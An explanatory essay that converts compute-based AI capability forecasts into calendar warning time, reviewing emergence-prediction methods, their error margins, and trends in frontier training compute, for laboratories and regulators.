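# How Much Calendar Time a Compute-Based AI Capability Forecast Gives Laboratories and Regulators

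## Why a compute multiple is not a date

A compute-based capability forecast predicts what artificial intelligence (AI) models will be able to do once developers train them with a given amount of computing power, or compute. The forecast usually states that amount as a multiple of the compute used for an existing model, such as four times as much, whereas most technology forecasts name a year. Forecasters favor this measure because the abilities of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have followed compute so closely. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, describes compute as the best available predictor of broad capabilities.

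Suppose a regulator receives a forecast that covers models trained with four times more compute than the largest model the forecasters used. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) predicted about that far ahead in its best cases. By the simplest calculation, this forecast gives the regulator a little over ten months. That figure rests on several doubtful assumptions, and whether ten months is enough depends on what the regulator has to do in that time.

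### The quantities involved

Training a language model means adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs improve. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or about 67 times as much. A forecast's compute multiple, written N, is the training compute of the model being forecast divided by that of the most compute-intensive model used to make the forecast. A forecasting method's forecast horizon is the largest N at which researchers have shown the method to work.

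Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses the most compute. The developer runs a very large amount of text or other data through the model so that it learns general patterns. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. They may train it further on a narrow dataset, such as radiological images, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs, such as a correct answer to a maths problem. Post-training also includes the tools they connect to the model and the methods they use to prompt it.

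Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (text kept out of its training data). At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of ln(2), or about 0.69. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 on one of the company's own datasets. Losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same text. They also leave out whatever reinforcement learning adds later, as Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

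A scaling law is an observed regularity that links the inputs of training to the performance of the resulting model. In the simplest version, pretraining loss L falls as a power of training compute C:

L = a · C⁻ᵇ

Researchers find the constants a and b by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. Fuller versions of the curve add a floor that the loss cannot go below. If b were 0.05, for example, four times more compute would lower the loss by about 7%, and the next fourfold increase would lower the remaining loss by about 7% again. Each time compute grows by the same factor, the loss falls by the same percentage, which is why forecasters work in multiples.

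The scaling law predicts loss, but a regulator cares about what a model can do. Snell and colleagues stress that the link between the two can be loose. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until their loss falls to a certain value, called the emergence point. Someone who has tested only models that haven't reached that point cannot tell, without a special method, whether success is one model away or ten.

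Developers also learn to get more out of the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given capability. According to an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter, the open model gpt-oss-20b took the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers dozens of academic subjects. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. A developer who doubles both over the same period has quadrupled effective compute, so a capability that forecasters expect at four times the compute may appear when training compute has only doubled.

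### From a multiple to months

To get from a multiple to a length of time one needs a growth rate. Let the training compute of the largest models grow by a factor g every year. After t years it stands at gᵗ times its starting level, and the forecast falls due when gᵗ equals N. Solving for t gives

warning time in years = ln(N) / ln(g)

If N = 4 and g = 5, the yearly growth factor that Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports for frontier language models since 2020, then t = 1.386 / 1.609 = 0.861 years, or about 10.3 months. The same dashboard gives a doubling time of 5.2 months, so a fourfold increase, which is two doublings, takes 10.4 months. The two results differ only because of rounding. Neither Epoch AI nor Snell and colleagues made this conversion, which combines one number from each.

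A compute multiple equal to one year's growth gives exactly one year of warning, so if compute grows fivefold a year, a fourfold multiple gives a little less than a year. Warning time grows with the logarithm of the multiple, N, so a large improvement in forecasting, measured in compute, can add only a modest amount of calendar time. To double the warning, a forecaster must square the multiple, for example from four to sixteen.

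Four assumptions lie behind that one line of algebra, and later sections test each of them.

**The formula assumes steady growth.** Epoch AI tested this assumption on past data. Starting from GPT-3, its researchers would have predicted a largest model of 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, if they assumed fourfold growth a year, and 3 × 10²⁵ if they assumed fivefold growth. Their estimate for GPT-4 falls between the two, so a constant rate worked well over those three years. But that rate is an average over separate training runs, and the next large run can come early or late. Trends in AI also don't always hold. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the losses OpenAI published had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.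 A faster fall in loss need not mean that compute is growing faster, but a formula with a single fixed g cannot account for any change in trend.

Converting a compute multiple into a date assumes that the forecast is right, but a forecast can put the emergence point in the wrong place. Warning time depends on the logarithm of the compute multiple, so even a moderate error can remove much of it. If forecasters expect a capability at four times the compute and it appears at twice, the warning is half as long as they expected.

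**Nothing but compute improves.** This assumption has been false for the past few years, though how much that matters is an open question. The Epoch AI essay concludes that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several times over each year, though its author thinks the published estimates are shaky. Bengio and colleagues add that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use. Both kinds of progress make a capability arrive sooner, and the formula omits them, so it overstates the warning time.

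The lead time runs from the day forecasters make the forecast to the day a developer finishes training the model, but both dates are open to dispute. A regulator cannot act on an unpublished forecast, and the public gets access to a model only on release, though the developer's staff may be using it before then. The forecasters' largest model must also be the largest in existence, or developers will already have covered part of the compute multiple. Snell and colleagues validated their method on small open models for which larger versions already existed. This was a sensible way to check the method, but it gave nobody advance notice. Forecasters get the ten months only if they apply such a method to the largest existing models.

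### Warning time and required time

Warning time is the calendar time between a usable forecast and the arrival of the capability. The formula estimates it under the four assumptions. To be usable, a forecast must reach the person who has to decide and be specific enough to act on. "Models will get better at biology" is too vague, but a prediction that models at four times the compute will pass a named test of laboratory troubleshooting might qualify.

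Required time is the calendar time a decision-maker needs to prepare, adopt and carry out a response. It depends on hiring, drafting, consultation, testing and votes rather than on compute, and it varies greatly between decision-makers. Snell and colleagues wrote that policymakers "will need time to assess, plan for, and prepare" for dangerous capabilities, but they report their results in FLOP and do not specify how much time policymakers need.

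A hypothetical laboratory needs three months to build and run a new safety test. With 10.3 months of warning, it can finish with about seven months to spare, and could even wait for a better forecast before committing staff. A hypothetical regulator needs eighteen months to take a rule from first draft to entry into force. If it starts work on the day of the same forecast, the capability arrives almost eight months before the rule takes effect and can protect anyone. The forecast is equally accurate in both cases, but it gives only the laboratory enough time to act.

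A forecast is meant to let people have their response in place before the event, which requires warning time to exceed required time. A shorter warning can still help. The regulator in the example would have been eighteen months late, rather than eight, had work begun only when the capability appeared, and where harm builds up gradually, those ten months may matter a great deal. Having the response ready in time matters most where a late one cannot repair the damage. For example, developers cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, after its release, so a rule on such releases comes too late if it takes effect after the first dangerous one.

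When warning time is too short, a decision-maker can try to lengthen it by acting on earlier and weaker evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting trade-off as an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who move too early may entrench ineffective measures and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Forecasts are attractive because they could provide evidence before the harm occurs, but longer-range forecasts are usually less certain, so part of the dilemma remains.

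The alternative is to cut the time a response requires. Some governments and companies do this with if-then commitments, which set out in advance what someone must do once a defined condition is met, such as a model passing a particular test. They then debate the right response before any forecast arrives, and only have to carry it out within the warning time.

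## How far ahead forecasts reach, measured in compute

How far a forecast can reach depends on whether any existing model can do part of the task. If successive models solve 10, 20 and 35 per cent of a set of programming problems, a forecaster can draw a curve through those scores and extend it to a larger model. The forecaster can't do this if every existing model is still short of the emergence point, because the scores don't yet show a trend.

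Forecasting a new danger usually poses the harder of these problems. A regulator worried about models that write working malicious software wants a warning before any model can do so, because part of the danger has already arrived once models succeed one time in five. Snell and colleagues use the term "emergence prediction" for locating the emergence point from models that have not reached it. When they studied the problem in 2024, they knew of no existing method for it.

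### Whether the jumps are real

Some researchers doubt that abilities emerge suddenly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts the "mirage" hypothesis of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, who argued that the jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right half the time will score about 0.1%, while one that gets each token right 90% of the time will score about 35%. The score can seem to jump even though accuracy on each token may have risen steadily. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a recent overview, notes that underlying measures such as token-level probability follow a smooth curve as models grow. If this explained every jump, forecasters could switch to a smoother score and extend the trend.

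The choice of metric doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored models on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar test in Chinese. They replaced right-or-wrong accuracy with the probability each model gave to the correct answer and with the Brier score, a continuous measure of prediction error. Performance still rose sharply only once pretraining loss fell below a certain value. The Brier score improved somewhat before that, but was still no better than random guessing. Snell and colleagues also saw emergence with a continuous score on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models that learned addition from different random starting points, and whose results fell into separate clusters even on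 a continuous measure.

A model's answer to a multiple-choice question depends on how much probability it gives to the wrong options as well as to the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability on wrong options as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict.

So the mirage argument holds for only some tasks, and even for those it solves just part of a regulator's problem. A smooth score can show that models are getting closer to writing working malware, but someone still has to work out what score a model will have when it first writes malware that runs.

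### Predicting emergence by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues base their forecasts on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. A model that scores at chance when given only a few worked examples in its prompt (the "few-shot" setting) may score well above chance after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning therefore moves the emergence point towards weaker models, those with a higher pretraining loss, and using more examples moves it further. A forecaster can fine-tune today's models on smaller and smaller datasets, measure how the emergence point moves back towards stronger models, and extrapolate to the few-shot case, in which no existing model has yet succeeded.

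The method uses two formulas. The first gives a model's score on the task as a function of its pretraining loss L:

score = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

Here B is roughly the chance score, E is the emergence point and A sets how steeply the score climbs once the loss has fallen below E. While L is larger than E, the middle term is zero and the score stays at B. The second formula lets the emergence point depend on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

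E(D) = k · (log D)^α + c

The researchers substitute E(D) for E in the first formula and fit A, B, k, α and c together to the results of all their fine-tuning runs. They give the smallest datasets the most weight because these are closest to the few-shot case. Then they set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which is five for MMLU, to get the predicted emergence point.

The main test used OpenLLaMA V1, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). The researchers fitted the formulas to between six and nine checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the 3-billion-parameter model. Checkpoints can stand in for separate models because, in these experiments, models of different sizes performed about equally well at the same loss. All the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance in the few-shot setting. The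 7- and 13-billion-parameter models passed the emergence point during training, so the researchers could compare the forecasts with the actual result. The four tasks were MMLU, CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (grade-school maths word problems) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical).

When the fit included all the small checkpoints, its predictions missed the true emergence point by 0.003 to 0.064 nats, the unit of loss with natural logarithms. To test how far ahead the method worked, the researchers withheld the latest checkpoints one after another and repeated the fit. They counted a prediction as successful if it fell within 0.1 nats of the true point. The horizon is the compute of the earliest model past the emergence point divided by that of the largest model in the earliest successful fit. It was a factor of 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

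On GSM8K, the fit succeeded with two checkpoints withheld, failed with three (an error of 0.110 nats) and succeeded again with four (0.044 nats). Snell and colleagues count the last success, which gives the figure of 3.9 times, and attribute the failure to noise. They may well be right, since 0.110 is a near miss, but a forecaster who does not yet know the outcome cannot tell a lucky fit from a sound one. Counting only the unbroken run of successes would cut the horizon to about 1.3 times, because that run ends at a checkpoint trained on 629 billion tokens, three times the 210 billion behind the 3.9 figure. Snell and colleagues do not report the 1.3 figure, which follows from their published results.

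The fits also depended heavily on the choice of data. The researchers had drawn two random samples of examples for every dataset size. The error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 1.557 nats when they used only the first sample of each pair, and to 0.035 nats when they used only the second.

### How much compute is 0.1 nats?

A tolerance of 0.1 nats sounds tight, but loss falls slowly as compute grows. Snell and colleagues did not convert their tolerance into compute for these four tasks. A published scaling law allows a rough conversion. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated a widely used law after finding errors in the original fit. With P for the number of parameters and T for the number of training tokens, their version is

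L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / T^0.3658

For a model with 3 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, the second term is 0.244 and the third is 0.085, which gives a loss of 2.146. To lower the loss by 0.1 without adding data, a developer must cut the second term to 0.144, which takes 4.6 times as many parameters. Training compute is roughly 6 × P × T, so it rises by the same factor. A developer who starts from 10²² FLOP and increases parameters and data together in the most efficient proportion needs about 8 times the compute for the same reduction.

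The figure is smaller for LLaMA 2, a series of open models from Meta. Snell and colleagues read off a loss of 1.675 for the 13-billion-parameter model and 1.575 for the 34-billion-parameter model, both trained on the same amount of data, so lowering the loss by 0.1 nats took 2.6 times the compute. None of these conversions is exact for OpenLLaMA, because each series has its own data and loss curve, but in all of them a reduction of 0.1 nats takes between 2.6 and 8 times the compute.

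The tolerance is therefore about as large as the horizon, and on CoLA and CommonsenseQA it is larger under every conversion. Under the most favourable conversion, a forecast that MMLU performance will emerge at 4.3 times the compute would count as a success if the true figure were anywhere from 1.7 to 11 times. Under the conversion of 4.6, the lower end falls below one, so a forecast could count as a success and still give no warning.

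Most of the errors were well inside the tolerance. The table gives the error of the fit that set each horizon and the equivalent factor in compute under the two smaller conversions (2.6 and 4.6 times per 0.1 nats). As before, the factors are calculated from the published numbers.

| Task | Horizon | Error at that horizon (nats) | Error as a factor in compute | Error with one more checkpoint withheld (nats) |
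|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3× | 0.076 | 2.1 to 2.9 | 0.664 |
| GSM8K | 3.9× | 0.044 | 1.5 to 1.8 | not reported |
| CoLA | 2.3× | 0.026 | 1.3 to 1.4 | 0.165 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9× | 0.003 | less than 1.1 | 0.985 |

The longest horizon came with the largest error. Given an error as large as the one the researchers made on MMLU, a forecast of "at 4.3 times the compute" could mean anywhere from about 2 to 9 times, even on the favourable conversion. Two of the failures in the last column are also very large, so forecasting slightly too far ahead may produce a useless answer rather than a less precise one.

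Snell and colleagues also gave each forecast a 90% interval. When the fit included all the small checkpoints, the true emergence point fell outside that interval on two of the four tasks. The ability emerged later than the interval allowed on MMLU and earlier on CoLA, where it emerged at a loss of 1.833 and the interval ran from 1.712 to 1.804. The CoLA miss is the worse kind for someone who relies on the forecast for warning, because the ability arrives before they expect it. Four tasks are too few to measure how reliable such intervals are, but these results give little reason to trust the stated 90%.

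### A forecast that nobody has checked

Besides those four tests on known answers, the researchers made one real forecast, for a set of difficult programming problems called APPS. Every LLaMA 2 model they tested scored close to zero on it, and the 70-billion-parameter model solved 0.16% of the problems at the first attempt. After fine-tuning the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models on subsets of the APPS training problems, they predicted that few-shot success would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with an interval of 250 to 500 billion. A second method of estimating the uncertainty gave a wider interval of 225 to 830 billion.

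Since the forecast holds the training data fixed, compute grows in proportion to parameters. The central estimate is 4.6 times the compute of the largest LLaMA 2 model, and the first interval runs from 3.6 to 7.1 times. The researchers could not check the forecast, because that would take a larger model trained on the same data, so it adds nothing to the record of accuracy. It does support, as they argue, the claim that fine-tuning also shifts the emergence point on harder tasks and in larger models.

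### Luck within a training run

Some of the error in such forecasts may be impossible to remove. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that abilities appear abruptly, at a point in training that depends on the model's random starting values. Larger models acquire them earlier and more often. If the same holds for the largest models, two training runs that differ only in their starting values could reach a dangerous ability at different times, and even the best forecast could give only a probability.

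A developer can reduce this uncertainty by monitoring the training run. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small two-layer models on an artificial language and tracked an internal mechanism that forms before the models learn to continue a pattern they saw earlier in the text. When the mechanism appeared, an alarm went off and a rule predicted an interval in which the ability would arrive. Howe set the rule before training new models to test it. The ability arrived within the interval in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten runs with a different artificial language.

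These forecasts were made in advance, which is rare in this field, but they don't reach far ahead. The ability arrived at about 1.19 times the training time at which the alarm went off, and since a run uses compute at a fairly steady rate, the compute multiple is also about 1.19. If that ratio held in a large run, an alarm on day 84 would mean the ability was due on day 100. The developer could use that time to pause and test the model, but it would be little use to a regulator. The method also only works if someone knows in advance which internal mechanism to watch. In a language where the mechanism was useful for other reasons, the simple alarm went off in all ten runs that Howe had deliberately prevented from developing the ability. A combined signal avoided those false alarms.

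### Tasks that models can already partly do

Forecasts reach much further once models have begun to succeed at a task. In the longest well-known example, OpenAI registered a forecast of GPT-4's score on part of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, before the model had finished training. The forecast was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it was accurate, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

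OpenAI made its thousandfold forecast under favourable conditions. It left out problems that some of the smaller models never solved, so the forecast covered only problems that the smaller models could already solve some of the time. It sorted these problems into six groups by difficulty and plotted the result for one of them. It had also designed its training methods to behave predictably as models grew, which an outside forecaster can't count on. The same report describes a task called Hindsight Neglect, on which models got worse as they grew until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extending the earlier curve would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

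Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tried a similar forecast on public models. They used Pythia, a family of eight open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and let each model attempt maths problems many times. The score was the chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed. With C for training compute, they fitted the curve

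−log(score) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

to the smaller models and compared its prediction with the actual result of the largest. For k of 1 or 100, the prediction was reliable if the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, or a hundredfold. For k of 10,000 the reach was about one and a half orders of magnitude, or thirtyfold.

This was a backtest, so the researchers already had the largest model's results when they fitted the curve. They also used a single family of models and excluded some checkpoints that earlier work had identified as abnormal. Still, repeated attempts can help forecasters detect early progress on some tasks that seem hopeless, as long as the true success rate is above zero. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average will probably fail on a single try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand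 tries.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, use a proxy that does not require the model to solve any problems. They run an expert's written solution through the model and record how well it predicts each token, for example how often the expert's token is among its five most likely choices. A model that could never find the solution alone may still rank the next step as likely when given the previous ones. On hard reasoning tests, they fitted a curve to this proxy over the early pretraining of OLMo-3-7B, an open model, and extended it to about four times the compute with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range. In post-training, they extrapolated to nearly twice the training compute, with an error of 3.8%.

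Those two results concern the proxy, which a forecaster still has to convert into a success rate. The researchers also used it to predict accuracy on ten easier multiple-choice tests, across an eighteenfold increase in compute. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 when forecasting from loss and 5.5 when forecasting from compute. These forecasts were also tested after the fact, on existing checkpoints that all came from one model of one size. The proxy could eventually help forecast emergence, because it changes while the score is still flat, but nobody has yet shown which value of the proxy marks the first success.

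*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pools models from many developers. It reduces the scores of 77 models on eight standard tests to three numbers per model, which capture about 97% of the variation between models. It then fits a smooth S-shaped curve from those numbers to performance on tasks that earlier work had labelled emergent. Curves fitted only to weaker models, some of them barely above chance, often predicted where performance would take off. On a word-unscrambling task, the mean squared error for stronger models was 0.004, compared with 0.013 for a curve based on training compute.

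Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024 and in September checked them against 20 models released since, with good results. Part of this check tested a forecast made in advance. But a new model can be placed on the curve only with its scores on the standard tests, which don't exist until it has been trained. To give warning before training, a forecaster must first predict those scores from compute. Ruan and colleagues found that the scores follow compute closely within a family of models, but the rate at which they improve with compute differs between families, so the results can't be converted into a single compute multiple.

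*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. The researchers estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute for models released in one period, then checked those estimates against models released in the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models scoring below the estimate was within two percentage points of 98%. On competition maths, the 98th percentile kept rising, a sign of gains made after pretraining. The researchers compared the periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so the study measures how well the estimates hold up over time but not whether they extend to larger models. Forecasts that extrapolate scores by date, without using compute, are a separate approach.

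### What would break these forecasts

Even on tasks where models have already begun to make progress, smooth curves are less common than the successful forecasts suggest. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the rest, performance fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or had too much noise or too little trend to extrapolate. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. More flexible methods may make some of these tasks predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to extrapolate scores, which cut the average error over 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99%.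 That test also used existing open models.

A change in training data can make a previously sound forecast wrong. Snell and colleagues compared OpenLLaMA V1 with V2, which used a different mixture of text and a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) but otherwise much the same recipe. The V2 models began to succeed on MMLU at a loss of 2.318, and the V1 models only at 2.226, with both losses measured on the same held-out text. The new data moved the emergence point 0.092 nats toward earlier arrival, nearly the whole tolerance. The method correctly predicted that V2 would succeed first, but only because the researchers had refitted it to small V2 models.

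A new architecture could cause a similar shift, as could distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs. Snell and colleagues tested neither, and they warn that their fits may not hold for them. They also doubt that fine-tuning on a single task will work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills. A forecaster can guard against some of these changes by fitting the curve to small models built the new way, but usually only the developer has those models before release.

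## How fast training compute grows

A fourfold forecast gives about ten months of warning if training compute grows fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six times a year for that growth rate. The warning is exactly twelve months at fourfold growth and 9.3 months at sixfold growth. These warning times are calculated by applying the warning-time formula to Epoch AI's growth rates.

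A difference of a couple of months in either direction matters little to a regulator who needs eighteen months. It would matter more if the growth rate of training compute had already changed without anyone outside the laboratories knowing, or if new capabilities no longer required larger training runs. Anthropic's recent disclosures make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

### How Epoch AI arrives at the figure

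Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 3,000 AI systems and estimates the training compute of as many as it can. To find the growth rate at the frontier, its researchers select the models that were among the five or ten largest by training compute when they were released. They plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line, which assumes that compute grows by a constant factor each year. They then repeat the fit on random resamples of the data to get a confidence interval for the growth rate.

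The estimated growth rate depends on the period chosen. In its 2024 survey, Epoch AI found that growth in the training compute of the largest language models slowed around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds. A single line fitted to data from June 2017 to May 2024 gives about tenfold growth a year, but growth after the slowdown was about fivefold. The interval for that later period was 3.1 to 7.3 times a year, so a forecast of what a fourfold increase in compute would bring could have given anywhere from 8.4 to 14.7 months' notice. A forecaster with only the data from before GPT-3 would have chosen a rate of 3.2 or 6.9 times a year, depending on whether they counted all notable models or just the largest.

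Developers seldom publish how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders often estimate it from the hardware. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, assumes that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, each capable of 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At full speed, those chips would need 32 days to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations. But chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. At 35% of full speed, the run would take about three months. Overestimating either the number of chips or the running time by a factor of two doubles the compute estimate.

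Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that Epoch AI's indirect estimates of training compute can be off by as much as a factor of 30. Half the models have no estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year.

Independent errors partly cancel when researchers fit a line through dozens of models. An error that affects all the recent models in the same direction does not cancel, but it changes the annual growth rate much less than it changes the compute estimates. Growth of five times a year multiplies compute by 3,125 over five years. If every estimate at the recent end were three times too high, the true factor would be about 1,040, or about four times a year, and a forecast tied to a fourfold increase in compute would give twelve months' warning instead of ten. If the estimates were all 30 times too high, growth would still be about 2.5 times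 a year and the warning would be about eighteen months.

Published data on training compute thin out after early 2025. The largest run on Epoch AI's public list is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Fivefold annual growth from there implies a run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Someone may have trained a model on that scale, but none appears in the public estimates. The fivefold rate for 2026 is therefore closer to an extrapolation than a measurement.

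### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Training compute is a product of four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × running time

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4 used about 24,000 A100s in 2022, and that two years later xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 each used perhaps 100,000 H100s. That is 4.2 times as many chips, and an H100 is about 3.3 times as fast as an A100, so more and faster chips account for a 14-fold increase in compute. The essay puts each model's total compute at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 15 times GPT-4's. By these estimates, longer running time and better use of the chips together added almost nothing.

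Longer runs contributed more across the wider set of models that Epoch AI studied. The factors behind compute growth multiply together, so researchers compare their logarithms. Epoch AI attributes 40% of the growth among the ten largest models, and 48% among the five largest, to the use of more chips. It attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training, so faster chips account for most of the remaining quarter or so. The share of peak chip speed that developers achieve has grown by a factor of about 1.1 a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left this out of its main analysis.

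Most of this growth comes from higher spending. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training is rising 3.5 times a year, while the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown about 1.5 times a year since 2023. Multiplying these rates gives growth of 5.2 times a year, close to the measured growth in compute. If developers stopped raising their budgets, improvements in performance per dollar would take about three and a half years to quadruple training compute.

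### What could slow the growth

Running time is the easiest of the components to analyse, because a developer eventually loses by training for longer. Suppose a laboratory wants the best possible model by a certain date and must fix its chips and methods when the run starts. By starting earlier it gets more training time, but it has to use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length d is worth

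d · e^(−r·d)

which is highest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times more performance per dollar each year. Then r = ln(3) + ln(1.35) = 1.40, and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. That matches Epoch AI's own central estimate, which has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. The faster methods improve, the shorter the best run becomes.

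Training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, and at that pace they would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then fall from 5 to about 3.6 times a year, and the fourfold forecast would give 13 months of warning. Epoch AI's earlier *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives a lower growth rate of 2.4 times a year for the computing power used in frontier runs, which would make the warning 19 months. Developers could offset the slowdown by using more chips, spreading a run over several sites or adding new chips mid-run.

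Training runs can grow faster than the total supply of AI chips only by taking a larger share of it. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold growth in 2023. If the largest runs grew no faster than chip sales, a forecast covering a fourfold increase in training compute would give about 18 months.

The leading laboratories still have room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's total had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's tripled in 2025. In the essay's illustration, two companies together start with a fifth of the supply, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their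 share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% after five. For the companies to keep growing fourfold after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps a trillion dollars. More recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show compute spending rising fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so neither company had run out of room by November 2026.

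A gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so developers must commit to the buildings for a training run long before the run starts. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that every further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. On its extrapolation, the first trillion-dollar computing cluster arrives around 2035 instead of around 2030. The argument applies to a laboratory's total compute, though, and training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for a while, according to the same analysis.

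So far, construction has kept up. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a growth rate of 3.3 times a year. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. A training run that used all of it for 90 days at 40% of peak speed would use about 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nine times the compute used to train Grok 4.

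Regulators can also watch data centre construction. Epoch AI tracks it through satellite images and building permits, and expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Two years of visible building work gives more notice than a fourfold compute forecast does. But regulators can learn from it only the largest training run a site could support, not what the resulting model will be able to do.

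### Frontier models well below the largest runs

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set performance records, and that Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026).

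The disclosed figure appears to cover reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) relays a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes post-training. A figure for pretraining alone would be less informative, because developers now put a good deal of compute into reinforcement learning.

Most of these Anthropic models used at most 10²⁶ FLOP in their entire training. That is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4 and only twice the 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI estimates for Google's Gemini Ultra, which came out in December 2023. If Anthropic's models had followed the fivefold yearly trend from Gemini Ultra, they would have used about 6 × 10²⁷ by the end of 2026, at least 60 times what most of them used.

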